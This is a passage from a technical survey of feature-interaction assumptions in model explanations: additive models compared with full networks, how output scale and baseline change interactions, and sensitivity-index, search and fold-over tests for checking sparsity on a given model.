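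*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves a different bias for transformers with random parameters. For long enough inputs, almost all of them have some input string on which flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged, and in experiments the bias remained after training. The paper infers that transformers should be effectively unable to learn the simplest case of factor sparsity, a function that returns the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the output. But Hahn and Rofin cite experiments in which transformers learned this function well, so results for random parameters may be a poor guide to what trained models can do.

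### Additive models that match full networks

Another way to test for low-order interactions is to train a model that has no others and compare its accuracy with an ordinary network's. Enouen and Liu (2022), in *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection*, train an ordinary neural network, score its interactions, and then train a sum of small networks, each of which receives only the features of one selected interaction. The table compares the two models on seven datasets, using the area under the ROC curve (higher is better) for the hospital and Higgs data and error (lower is better) for the others.

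| Dataset | Features | Additive, up to pairs | Additive, up to order five | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household energy use | 30 | 0.763 | 0.801 | 0.945 |
| Bicycle rentals | 13 | 0.127 | 0.149 | 0.374 |
| California house prices | 8 | 0.302 | 0.272 | 0.283 |
| Wine quality | 12 | 0.497 | 0.484 | 0.495 |
| Year of a song | 90 | 0.842 | 0.821 | 0.791 |
| Hospital deaths | 30 | 0.855 | 0.856 | 0.844 |
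| Higgs boson | 28 | 0.795 | 0.802 | 0.823 |

The additive models with interactions up to order five did better than the full network on five of the seven datasets. On the energy data, a model with main effects alone did best, with an error of 0.718. Enouen and Liu's results cast doubt on their conclusion that the song and Higgs data contain important interactions of order six or higher. NODE-GA²M, another additive model in the comparison, has no interactions above pairs, but it scored 0.806 on the songs and 0.811 on the Higgs data, better than their fifth-order model on both. At least part of the full network's lead on these two datasets must have another cause, such as the small size of the additive model's component networks.

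The sparsity here is built in, so these results concern the prediction task more than the full network. They show that a few low-order interactions are enough to predict well. A full network trained on the same data may still use others, and fitting them may be why it did worse. The bicycle data also give some support for factor sparsity. Three of the 13 features explain 84% of the variance, through the effect of temperature and an interaction between the hour and whether it is a working day.

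*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) applied the same selection method to medical data on diabetes (8 features) and heart disease (13 features). The selected interactions had at most three or four features and did not link features into larger groups. Accuracy was lower than the full networks' by 2.6 percentage points for diabetes (four of 154 test patients) and 3.3 points for heart disease (two of 61). These differences are too small to show that the full networks had found anything more.

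### When interactions are not sparse

Ren and colleagues list five cases in which a network's dividends are not sparse:

- The output contains random noise.
- The output depends only on how many features the user keeps, for example on whether the number is odd.
- The model computes an OR among many features, such as recognizing the sky from any one of several blue patches.
- The output is a periodic function of the features.
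- The task depends on every part of the input, like finding the parity of a long string.

Small noise in a model's outputs can cause large errors in high-order dividends. A dividend of order k combines 2^k outputs, so independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each output gives a tenth-order dividend an error with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Language models can have such noise if their outputs vary slightly between runs or if the user estimates a probability by sampling answers.

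An OR of k features has 2^k − 1 non-zero dividends, +1 for every set of odd size and −1 for every set of even size. It can meet the first condition set by Ren and colleagues, although they exclude it for violating that condition. In their language-model experiment, M was 9, which rules out only the interaction among all ten words. An OR of nine of the ten words has no interaction above order nine, so it meets the first condition. It also meets the second condition, and the third with q = 1, yet it has 511 non-zero dividends. The theorem still holds because the dividends change sign from one order to the next, which makes δ large and the bound too loose to be useful.

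The opposite can also happen. If a question needs two facts that are in different sentences, the model never answers correctly with only one sentence kept, so ū(1) is zero. It does answer correctly with all sentences kept, so no value of q satisfies the third condition. This function is an AND with only one dividend, which is as sparse as an interaction can be, but the theorem does not cover it.

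Questions that need several facts can also have many interactions if the document repeats itself. Suppose a 100-sentence document states each of two facts in three different sentences, and the model needs one sentence for each fact. The function is then an AND of two ORs, with only six active features but 7 × 7 = 49 non-zero dividends of orders two to six. Factor sparsity holds, but a limit of order two fails completely. Adding any single sentence to the baseline doesn't change the output, and neither does removing any single sentence from the full document. KernelSHAP run only on these outermost sets would therefore give all 100 sentences an attribution of 0.01, although the true values are 1/6 for each of the six active sentences and zero for the rest.

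SPEX found an interaction among the sentences needed to answer a HotpotQA question, but its faithfulness on DROP was limited, so it is unclear how common such interactions are.

### Which expansion the user counts in

The number of interactions in a model can depend on whether we count dividends or Fourier coefficients. Suppose v is +1 when the user keeps an odd number of features and −1 otherwise. Every dividend is non-zero, and those of order k have size 2^k, but the Fourier expansion is a single product of all the z's, with a coefficient of +1 or −1. A large AND has only one non-zero dividend but many non-zero Fourier coefficients. Ren and colleagues counted dividends, while SPEX and ProxySPEX look for Fourier coefficients, so evidence for one kind of sparsity does not automatically support the other.

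This problem affects only effect sparsity. Factor sparsity and a strict limit on order do not depend on which expansion the user chooses.

### Output scale

The output scale can change the order of the interactions themselves. Suppose a model predicts the cost of an insurance claim. The baseline prediction is 100, and three features multiply it by 1.5, 2 and 3:

v = 100 × 1.5^x₁ × 2^x₂ × 3^x₃

Since x is either 0 or 1, 1.5^x₁ equals 1 + 0.5x₁, and the other factors are 1 + x₂ and 1 + 2x₃. Multiplying them out gives every possible dividend, while taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

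| Features | Dividend of v | Dividend of log v |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 200 | 1.10 |
| 1, 2 | 50 | 0 |
| 1, 3 | 100 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 200 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 100 | 0 |
| Sum | 800 | 2.20 |

On the log scale, four evaluations give exact Shapley values, which assign 18%, 32% and 50% of the total to the three features. On the original scale, the exact values are 158, 258 and 383, or 20%, 32% and 48%. The percentages are close, but they are shares of different totals, so a user who needs attributions in money cannot simply convert the log-scale values.

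The contrast grows with the number of features. If 20 features each double the output, v has 1,048,575 dividends of equal size and log v has 20. The mean dimension of v is only 2.3 by Hoyt and Owen's formula for products. Yet with all features kept, the 20 main effects account for about 0.002% of the total rise. Nearly all of a single prediction can therefore come from high-order interactions even when the mean dimension is low.

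The same issue arises with classifiers when the user chooses between log-odds and probability. Suppose the log-odds start at −6 and each of three features adds 4. The probability is then 0.002 with no features, 0.12 with one, 0.88 with two and 0.998 with all three. The log-odds have no interactions, but for the probability each main effect is 0.12, each pair dividend is 0.64 and the three-way dividend is −1.29, the largest in magnitude.

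Nearly all the favourable evidence for classifiers comes from analyses of log-odds or of scores not yet converted to probabilities. Ren and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues analysed log-odds, Hoyt and Owen used the unconverted scores, and Enouen and Liu's additive classifiers sum log-odds. These results provide little evidence about attributions of probabilities. Taking a logarithm does not always help, as the wet-clutch experiment showed.

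### Baseline

Herren and colleagues compared four baselines on small functions of three features, all of which equal 1 in the target. The table gives the Shapley values for two of the functions, −2X₁ + 1.5X₂ + 0.5X₃ and the same function with −2X₂X₃ added.

| Baseline | Without the product | With −2X₂X₃ |
|---|---|---|
| Average over independent features with mean 0 | −2.00, 1.50, 0.50 | −2.00, 0.50, −0.50 |
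| Average over correlated features, matching the target on the kept ones | −0.39, −0.03, 0.41 | −0.47, −0.01, −0.02 |
| Average over independent features close to the target | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| A single row of zeros | −2.00, 1.50, 0.50 | −2.00, 0.50, −0.50 |

The comparison covers only Shapley values, but the interactions can be calculated from the same functions. If the baseline is a single row in which features 2 and 3 both equal b, the pair's dividend is −2(1 − b)², which is −2 for b = 0, −0.5 for b = 0.5 and zero for b = 1. With the correlated baseline, even the function without a product has interactions. The correlations Herren and colleagues chose give pair dividends of 0.15, −0.08 and −0.30 and a three-way dividend of −0.08.

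Both the size and the order of the interactions can therefore change with the baseline.

### Words, sentences and patches

Grouping features can lower the order of interactions and never raises it. When the user switches all the words of a sentence on or off together, an interaction among five words of that sentence becomes part of the sentence's main effect. If the five words come from two sentences, their interaction becomes one of order two. The same applies to pixels grouped into patches.

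Factor sparsity, measured as the share of features that are active, may be harder to satisfy when the features are sentences instead of words. Suppose a document has 1,000 words in 50 sentences, and five words are active, each in a different sentence. The active share rises from 0.5% of words to 10% of sentences. The search is still easier because there are fewer features, but the attribution no longer shows which word in a sentence matters.

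Features need not be parts that a person would recognize. Neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, so Hahn and Feinauer added a layer to their image networks so that they could vary uncorrelated combinations of pixels instead of individual pixels. This changes the value function, and therefore its interactions, but not the network's predictions.

### Which assumption suits which model

For models of tabular data, the evidence for a low limit on interaction order is stronger than the evidence for factor sparsity. Additive models matched or beat full networks on most of the datasets above, usually with interactions of order three or less. Adding third-order terms also improved Shapley estimates in the *PolySHAP* experiments, so a limit of three is safer than a limit of two. Factor sparsity may also hold, but it is less useful with only 8 to 90 features.

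For image classifiers, the evidence favours low-order interactions on average, but it comes mainly from one digit-classification network and applies only to scores before they are converted to probabilities. It gives no reason to expect that only a few pixels matter.

For language models, the more plausible assumption depends on the task. When a model scores the tone of a short text, many words contribute and pairs account for much of what a linear explanation misses, so a limit on interaction order is more plausible. Factor sparsity has more support when a model answers a question from a long document. In the *ContextCite* experiments, few sentences were usually relevant, but the order of their interactions can be as high as the number of sentences that state the necessary facts. A user who limits the order to two or three here may miss the interaction that produces the answer.

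The evidence for language models is also limited in scale. Ren and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues measured models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. The measurements with complete sets of dividends cover ten words at a time.

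## Testing the assumptions on the model at hand

A user can test whether a particular model has few active features or only low-order interactions. Published measurements can't show whether either is true of that model. Some tests sample many inputs and describe the model as a whole, while others vary the features of a single input and so apply to one prediction.

### First-order and total indices

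Sensitivity analysts measure a feature's importance by its share of the output's variance over random inputs. They use two indices:

S_i = Var( E[output | feature i] ) / Var(output)

S_Ti = E[ Var(output | all features except i) ] / Var(output)

The first-order index S_i is the share of the model's output variance due to a feature's main effect. The total index S_Ti also includes every interaction involving that feature. Both assume that the features vary independently.

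The running example, v = 1.75 + 1.25z₁ + 0.75z₂ + 0.25z₁z₂, has a variance of 1.25² + 0.75² + 0.25² = 2.1875, so

S_1 = 1.5625 / 2.1875 = 0.71 and S_T1 = (1.5625 + 0.0625) / 2.1875 = 0.74

S_2 = 0.5625 / 2.1875 = 0.26 and S_T2 = (0.5625 + 0.0625) / 2.1875 = 0.29

Herren and colleagues recommend using the ratio of a feature's first-order index to its total index, S_i/S_Ti, to measure how much the feature interacts with others. The ratio is 0.96 for feature 1 and 0.90 for feature 2, so interactions matter little. The other four features have total indices of zero, which confirms factor sparsity. In a model that computes z₁z₂, by contrast, both features have a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1, so the ratio is 0.

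Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2022), in *sensobol*, use the Ishigami function, a standard test case whose third input has no first-order effect but changes the output by interacting with the first. A main-effect screen would drop this input, but its total index, which includes interactions, shows that it is active.

The ratio doesn't show whether a feature interacts with one partner or with nine. The sums of the indices give a partial answer, because

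(ΣS_Ti − ΣS_i) / (1 − ΣS_i)

is the average order of the interactions, weighted by variance. It equals 2 only if all interactions are pairs.

| | v = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ | with 3x₁x₂x₃ added |
|---|---|---|
| S_1/S_T1 | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| S_2/S_T2 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| S_3/S_T3 | – | 0.25 |
| Variance due to interactions | 2.9% | 16.7% |
| Average order of interactions | 2 | 2.17 |

When interactions are weak, this formula divides one small number by another, so it needs precise estimates of the indices.

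To estimate the indices, the user draws two independent lists of N random inputs, A and B. For each feature i, the user also makes a copy of A in which that feature's values come from B. Each row of the copy differs from the same row of A only in feature i, and half the mean squared difference between the model's outputs on the two lists estimates S_Ti times the output variance. The copy and B have only feature i in common, so comparing their outputs gives an estimate of S_i in a similar way. With p features, this takes N(p + 2) model evaluations, or 102,000 for 100 features and N = 1,000. If the model is deterministic, the estimated total index of an inert feature is always exactly zero, so any feature with a nonzero estimate is active.

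Other software provides the same information in different ways. The package hstats calculates the share of the variability in predictions that comes from each feature's interactions, and has a separate statistic for three-way interactions. *ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) fits main effects and pairwise interactions to a trained network's outputs on a grid of inputs. The variance on the grid that such a fit leaves unexplained is due to interactions among three or more features.

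### Hooker's two searches

The indices show which features interact but not which groups they form. Giles Hooker's searches, published in 2004, build a list of the main effects and interactions that account for most of the variance. To decide what to examine first, Herren and colleagues score each set of features by its cost of exclusion. This is the mean squared error that remains after removing the set's own term and the terms of all larger sets that contain it:

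cost(s) = Σ σ²(u), summed over all sets u that contain s

For a single feature, the cost is the total index times the variance. For a pair, the user evaluates four versions of each random input, with both features, either one or neither taken from a second random input. The quantity to square is f(both) − f(first) − f(second) + f(neither), and a quarter of its mean square is the cost. (The general formula that Herren and colleagues print omits the minus signs.)

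The breadth-first search assumes that interactions are mostly of low order:

1. Estimate the variance of the output and choose a tolerance ε.
2. Score every single feature and sort the features from the highest cost to the lowest.
3. Add them to the list in that order, keeping a running total of their own variances σ²(u).
4. Stop when the total exceeds 1 − ε of the output's variance. If the single features are not enough, continue with pairs, then triples.

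Herren and colleagues tried the score on X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₂X₃. For independent inputs distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, the exact values are:

| Set | Own variance | Cost of exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| {2} and {3} | 0.1875 each | 0.1944 each |
| {1} | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| {2, 3} | 0.0069 | 0.0069 |

The three main effects account for 98.5% of the variance. With ε = 0.05, the search stops before it reaches the pair, and with ε = 0.01, it stops after adding the pair. In 100 simulations with 500 random inputs each, Herren and colleagues got the correct ranking every time. This was an easy test, with three features and one interaction. The ranking also depends on the inputs. If they followed a standard normal distribution, {1} and {2, 3} would have equal costs.

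If the search does not stop at a low order, that is a sign that the model has higher-order interactions. The list of interactions it finds applies to the whole model, so the user can reuse it for every prediction.

Scoring every pair of 100 features with 500 random inputs takes 500 × (1 + 100 + 4,950), or about 2.5 million evaluations. The user can avoid most of them, because a set's score is never higher than that of any of its subsets. If only five features have non-negligible scores, the user needs to score only their ten pairs, which reduces the total to 55,500 evaluations.

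Hooker's depth-first search, which assumes factor sparsity, has only 31 sets of features to examine if five features are active. *Meta-ANOVA* (2024) also uses the trained model to rule out unnecessary interactions, then fits a simpler model using those that remain.

### Indices for one prediction

The same indices can describe a single prediction if the random inputs are altered copies of the input being explained. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, divided each image into 121 patches and faded them by random amounts. With N = 32, this took 32 × 123 = 3,936 evaluations. In a picture of a lynx, the tips of the ears mattered only when an eye was visible, so their total index was much larger than their first-order index.

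Ranking features takes fewer evaluations than computing their exact attribution values. In a test on 500 images with 49 patches each, the ranking after 1,000 evaluations had a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking after 10,000. Both rankings come from the same method, so the correlation measures how stable the estimates are.

In *Making Sense of Dependence*, Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022) keep each patch with probability one half and measure how strongly the output depends on each patch and each pair of patches. They use the same model runs to score all patches and pairs, so the number of runs does not have to grow with the number of pairs.

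A high pair score doesn't prove that two patches interact. The method compares outputs with a nonlinear similarity function, so even z₁ + z₂, which has no interaction, gets a positive pair score. With a linear similarity function, the score would be a quarter of the squared Fourier coefficient of z₁z₂, which is zero for this sum. The scores are therefore better for choosing which pairs to examine than for testing whether they interact.

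### Repeating the attribution with a second design

If interactions involve at most two features, paired KernelSHAP gives the exact Shapley values on every minimal design. Mayer and Wüthrich use this as a test. If two minimal designs give different attributions for the same prediction, the value function must contain an interaction among three or more features.

One order and its reverse form a minimal design, so the user can simply repeat the calculation with another order. For the running example with 3x₁x₂x₃ added, two orders give:

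| Feature | Order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | Order 2, 3, 1, 4, 5, 6 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

The two orders give different attributions for features 2 and 3, which proves that a larger interaction exists. They give the same attribution for feature 1, but it is wrong. Each order splits the triple's dividend of 3 between the features that come first and last among the three, and the middle one gets none. Two random orders have the same middle feature one time in three, and all their attributions then match. A third random order reduces the chance of missing the triple to one in nine.

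In Mayer and Wüthrich's example with five features, one order and its reverse gave 1.4810 for a feature whose Shapley value was 0.5998, but the total for the three features that interacted at higher order was still correct. If a group of features does not interact with the rest, every order gives the group the correct total. So if a group's total stays constant over many orders while the attributions inside it vary, this suggests that the interaction is inside the group.

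If every minimal design gives identical answers, this proves only that the odd part of v has no interactions. Shapley values depend only on the odd part, so the attributions are then exact. Mayer and Wüthrich's stronger claim, that such agreement would prove that no interaction exceeds order two, is not quite right. For v = z₁z₂z₃z₄, every paired design returns zero for all features, although the interaction is of order four.

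With 100 features, a second order takes 198 more evaluations, since v(none) and v(all) are already known. A single new pair of sets is a cheaper check. If the attributions are exact because interactions stop at order two, then

v(S) − v(complement of S) = (sum of φᵢ over features in S) − (sum of φᵢ over the others)

In the example, the model outputs 1 for S = {2} and 2 for its complement, so the difference is −1. The first order's attributions predict a difference of 1.5 − 5.5 = −4. Two evaluations are enough to reveal the problem here, although other pairs might happen to match.

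A trained model will rarely satisfy the assumption exactly, so small disagreements are normal. Whether they matter depends on the size of the attributions. A spread of 0.01 matters little for a feature with an attribution of 2, but makes the sign of an attribution of 0.005 uncertain. When the user draws sets at random, Mayer and Wüthrich's formula for the sampling error gives error bars. In their example with four features, the predicted errors closely matched the spread over 1,000 repetitions, even with 256 samples each. This was a favourable case, because four features have only 14 sets apart from the empty and full ones.

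### Predicting fresh feature sets

A perfect fit to the evaluations used to produce an explanation is weak evidence that the explanation is faithful, so the user can draw new random sets after fitting and calculate faithfulness on those.

A fitted function's R² on fresh sets can test either assumption. If a function with only main effects and pairwise interactions reaches 0.95, interactions above order two account for at most about 5% of the variance. If a function of five chosen features reaches 0.95, those five are enough to account for about 95% of the variance. A low R² is harder to interpret, because the fit may have had too few evaluations to estimate its coefficients.

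A hundred fresh sets are often enough to estimate the unexplained share, 1 − R². If the outputs and errors are roughly normally distributed, the estimate is typically off by about 20% of its value, so a true R² of 0.95 would usually come out between 0.94 and 0.96.

Testing Shapley values directly in this way can be misleading, since even the exact values reach only 0.43 for the running example with its third-order term. Predicting the differences between sets and their complements is a fairer check, because these differences depend only on the odd part of v. Here the exact values reach 0.96, falling short of 1 because of higher-order interactions, and the incorrect values from the first order reach 0.87.

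### Runs that separate aliases

If a test suggests that a design has mixed up two effects, the user can add runs that separate them. One way is a fold-over, which repeats the design with the settings of some or all factors reversed. Reversing every factor gives the complements that paired sampling already includes. Reversing only one factor changes the sign of its main effect and of every interaction that includes it, relative to all other effects.

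The injection-moulding experiment left an effect of 4.6 that could come from any of four interactions, only one of which includes holding pressure. Repeating the 16 runs with holding pressure reversed would change the sign of that interaction and leave the other three unchanged. The new estimate would be about −4.6 if that interaction were the only active one, and would stay near 4.6 if it were inert.

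The same step fixes the earlier design in which eight paired runs gave feature 1 all the credit for z₂z₃z₄. Reversing feature 1 in those runs produces the eight missing sets, and KernelSHAP on all 16 sets returns the exact Shapley values.

A full fold-over is often unnecessary for a deterministic model, because there is no noise to average out. The user only needs to evaluate a set of features for which the competing explanations predict different outputs. In the first section, 23 evaluations were not enough to tell whether the running example had an extra term 3x₁x₂x₃ or 3x₄x₅x₆. Keeping only features 1, 2 and 3 gives 7 in the first case and 4 in the second, so one more evaluation decides between them.

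### A model that passes on average

Indices and searches that sample the whole population can miss problems that affect only a few inputs. Suppose a lender's model outputs z₁ for most applicants but z₁ + z₂z₃z₄ for the 1% with no credit history. With independent features, the extra term contributes 0.01 to a total variance of 1.01. The model therefore passes both tests at ε = 0.05 and appears to have one active feature and no interactions.

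For an applicant from the 1% with all four features at +1, the output is 2, compared with −1 for a baseline with a credit history and all four features at −1. One unit of this three-unit difference comes from an interaction among features 2, 3 and 4 and the missing credit history. An attribution based on the results for the whole model would omit that unit or assign it to feature 1. Only a test on the applicant's own value function would reveal this error.

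### Interactions that random sets rarely trigger

Tests on a single input can also miss an interaction that appears only when nearly all features are kept. In the earlier example v = x₁ + x₂x₃⋯x₁₁, the second term is an AND of ten features. If the user keeps each feature with probability one half, that term is nonzero in about one of every 1,024 evaluations.

| Fresh random sets | Chance that none triggers the AND |
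|---|---|
| 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 38% |
| 3,067 | 5% |

The AND supplies half of v(all) − v(none), yet an explanation that uses only feature 1 has a faithfulness of exactly 1 when no set triggers the AND, and about 0.996 when one set in 1,000 does. The total indices have the same weakness when estimated from half-size sets.

Fel and colleagues had a similar difficulty with film reviews. Removing half of the words often removed those that decided the sentiment, and their method identified important words less well than removing one word at a time. On their deletion test, where lower is better, the method's total indices scored 0.662 for the language model BERT, while single deletions scored 0.531. Removing far fewer words per run improved the total indices' score to 0.527.

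Sets close to the full input are therefore a useful addition to the test. If the user keeps each feature with probability 0.95, about 60% of sets contain all ten features of the AND. Evaluating v(all) also reveals the error here, because an attribution to feature 1 alone predicts an output of 1, while the actual output is 2. This comparison doesn't work for methods such as KernelSHAP, which force the attributions to add up to the correct total.

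Nearly full sets tend to miss the opposite kind of interaction. If ten sentences state the same fact, deleting 5% of the sentences almost never removes all ten. A test that includes small, medium and large sets can detect both kinds.

### When the test costs more than the attribution

For 100 features, attributions that are exact up to order two take 200 evaluations. Most of the tests take at least as many:

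| Test | Evaluations with p = 100 | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Second order and its reverse | 198 | one prediction |
| 100 fresh sets and their complements | 200 | one prediction |
| Indices from altered copies, N = 32 | 3,264 | one prediction |
| Indices over the data, N = 1,000 | 102,000 | the whole model |
| Cost of exclusion for all pairs, 500 inputs | 2.5 million | the whole model |

Testing the whole model is more practical when the user has many predictions to explain. Tests that take 102,000 evaluations add only about ten per prediction if there are 10,000 predictions, but they still cannot rule out a failure on a particular input. For a few predictions, it makes more sense to use the evaluations to compute the attributions. The same 102,000 evaluations would be enough to compute ten sets of attributions with Hu and Wang's formula, which is exact up to order four.
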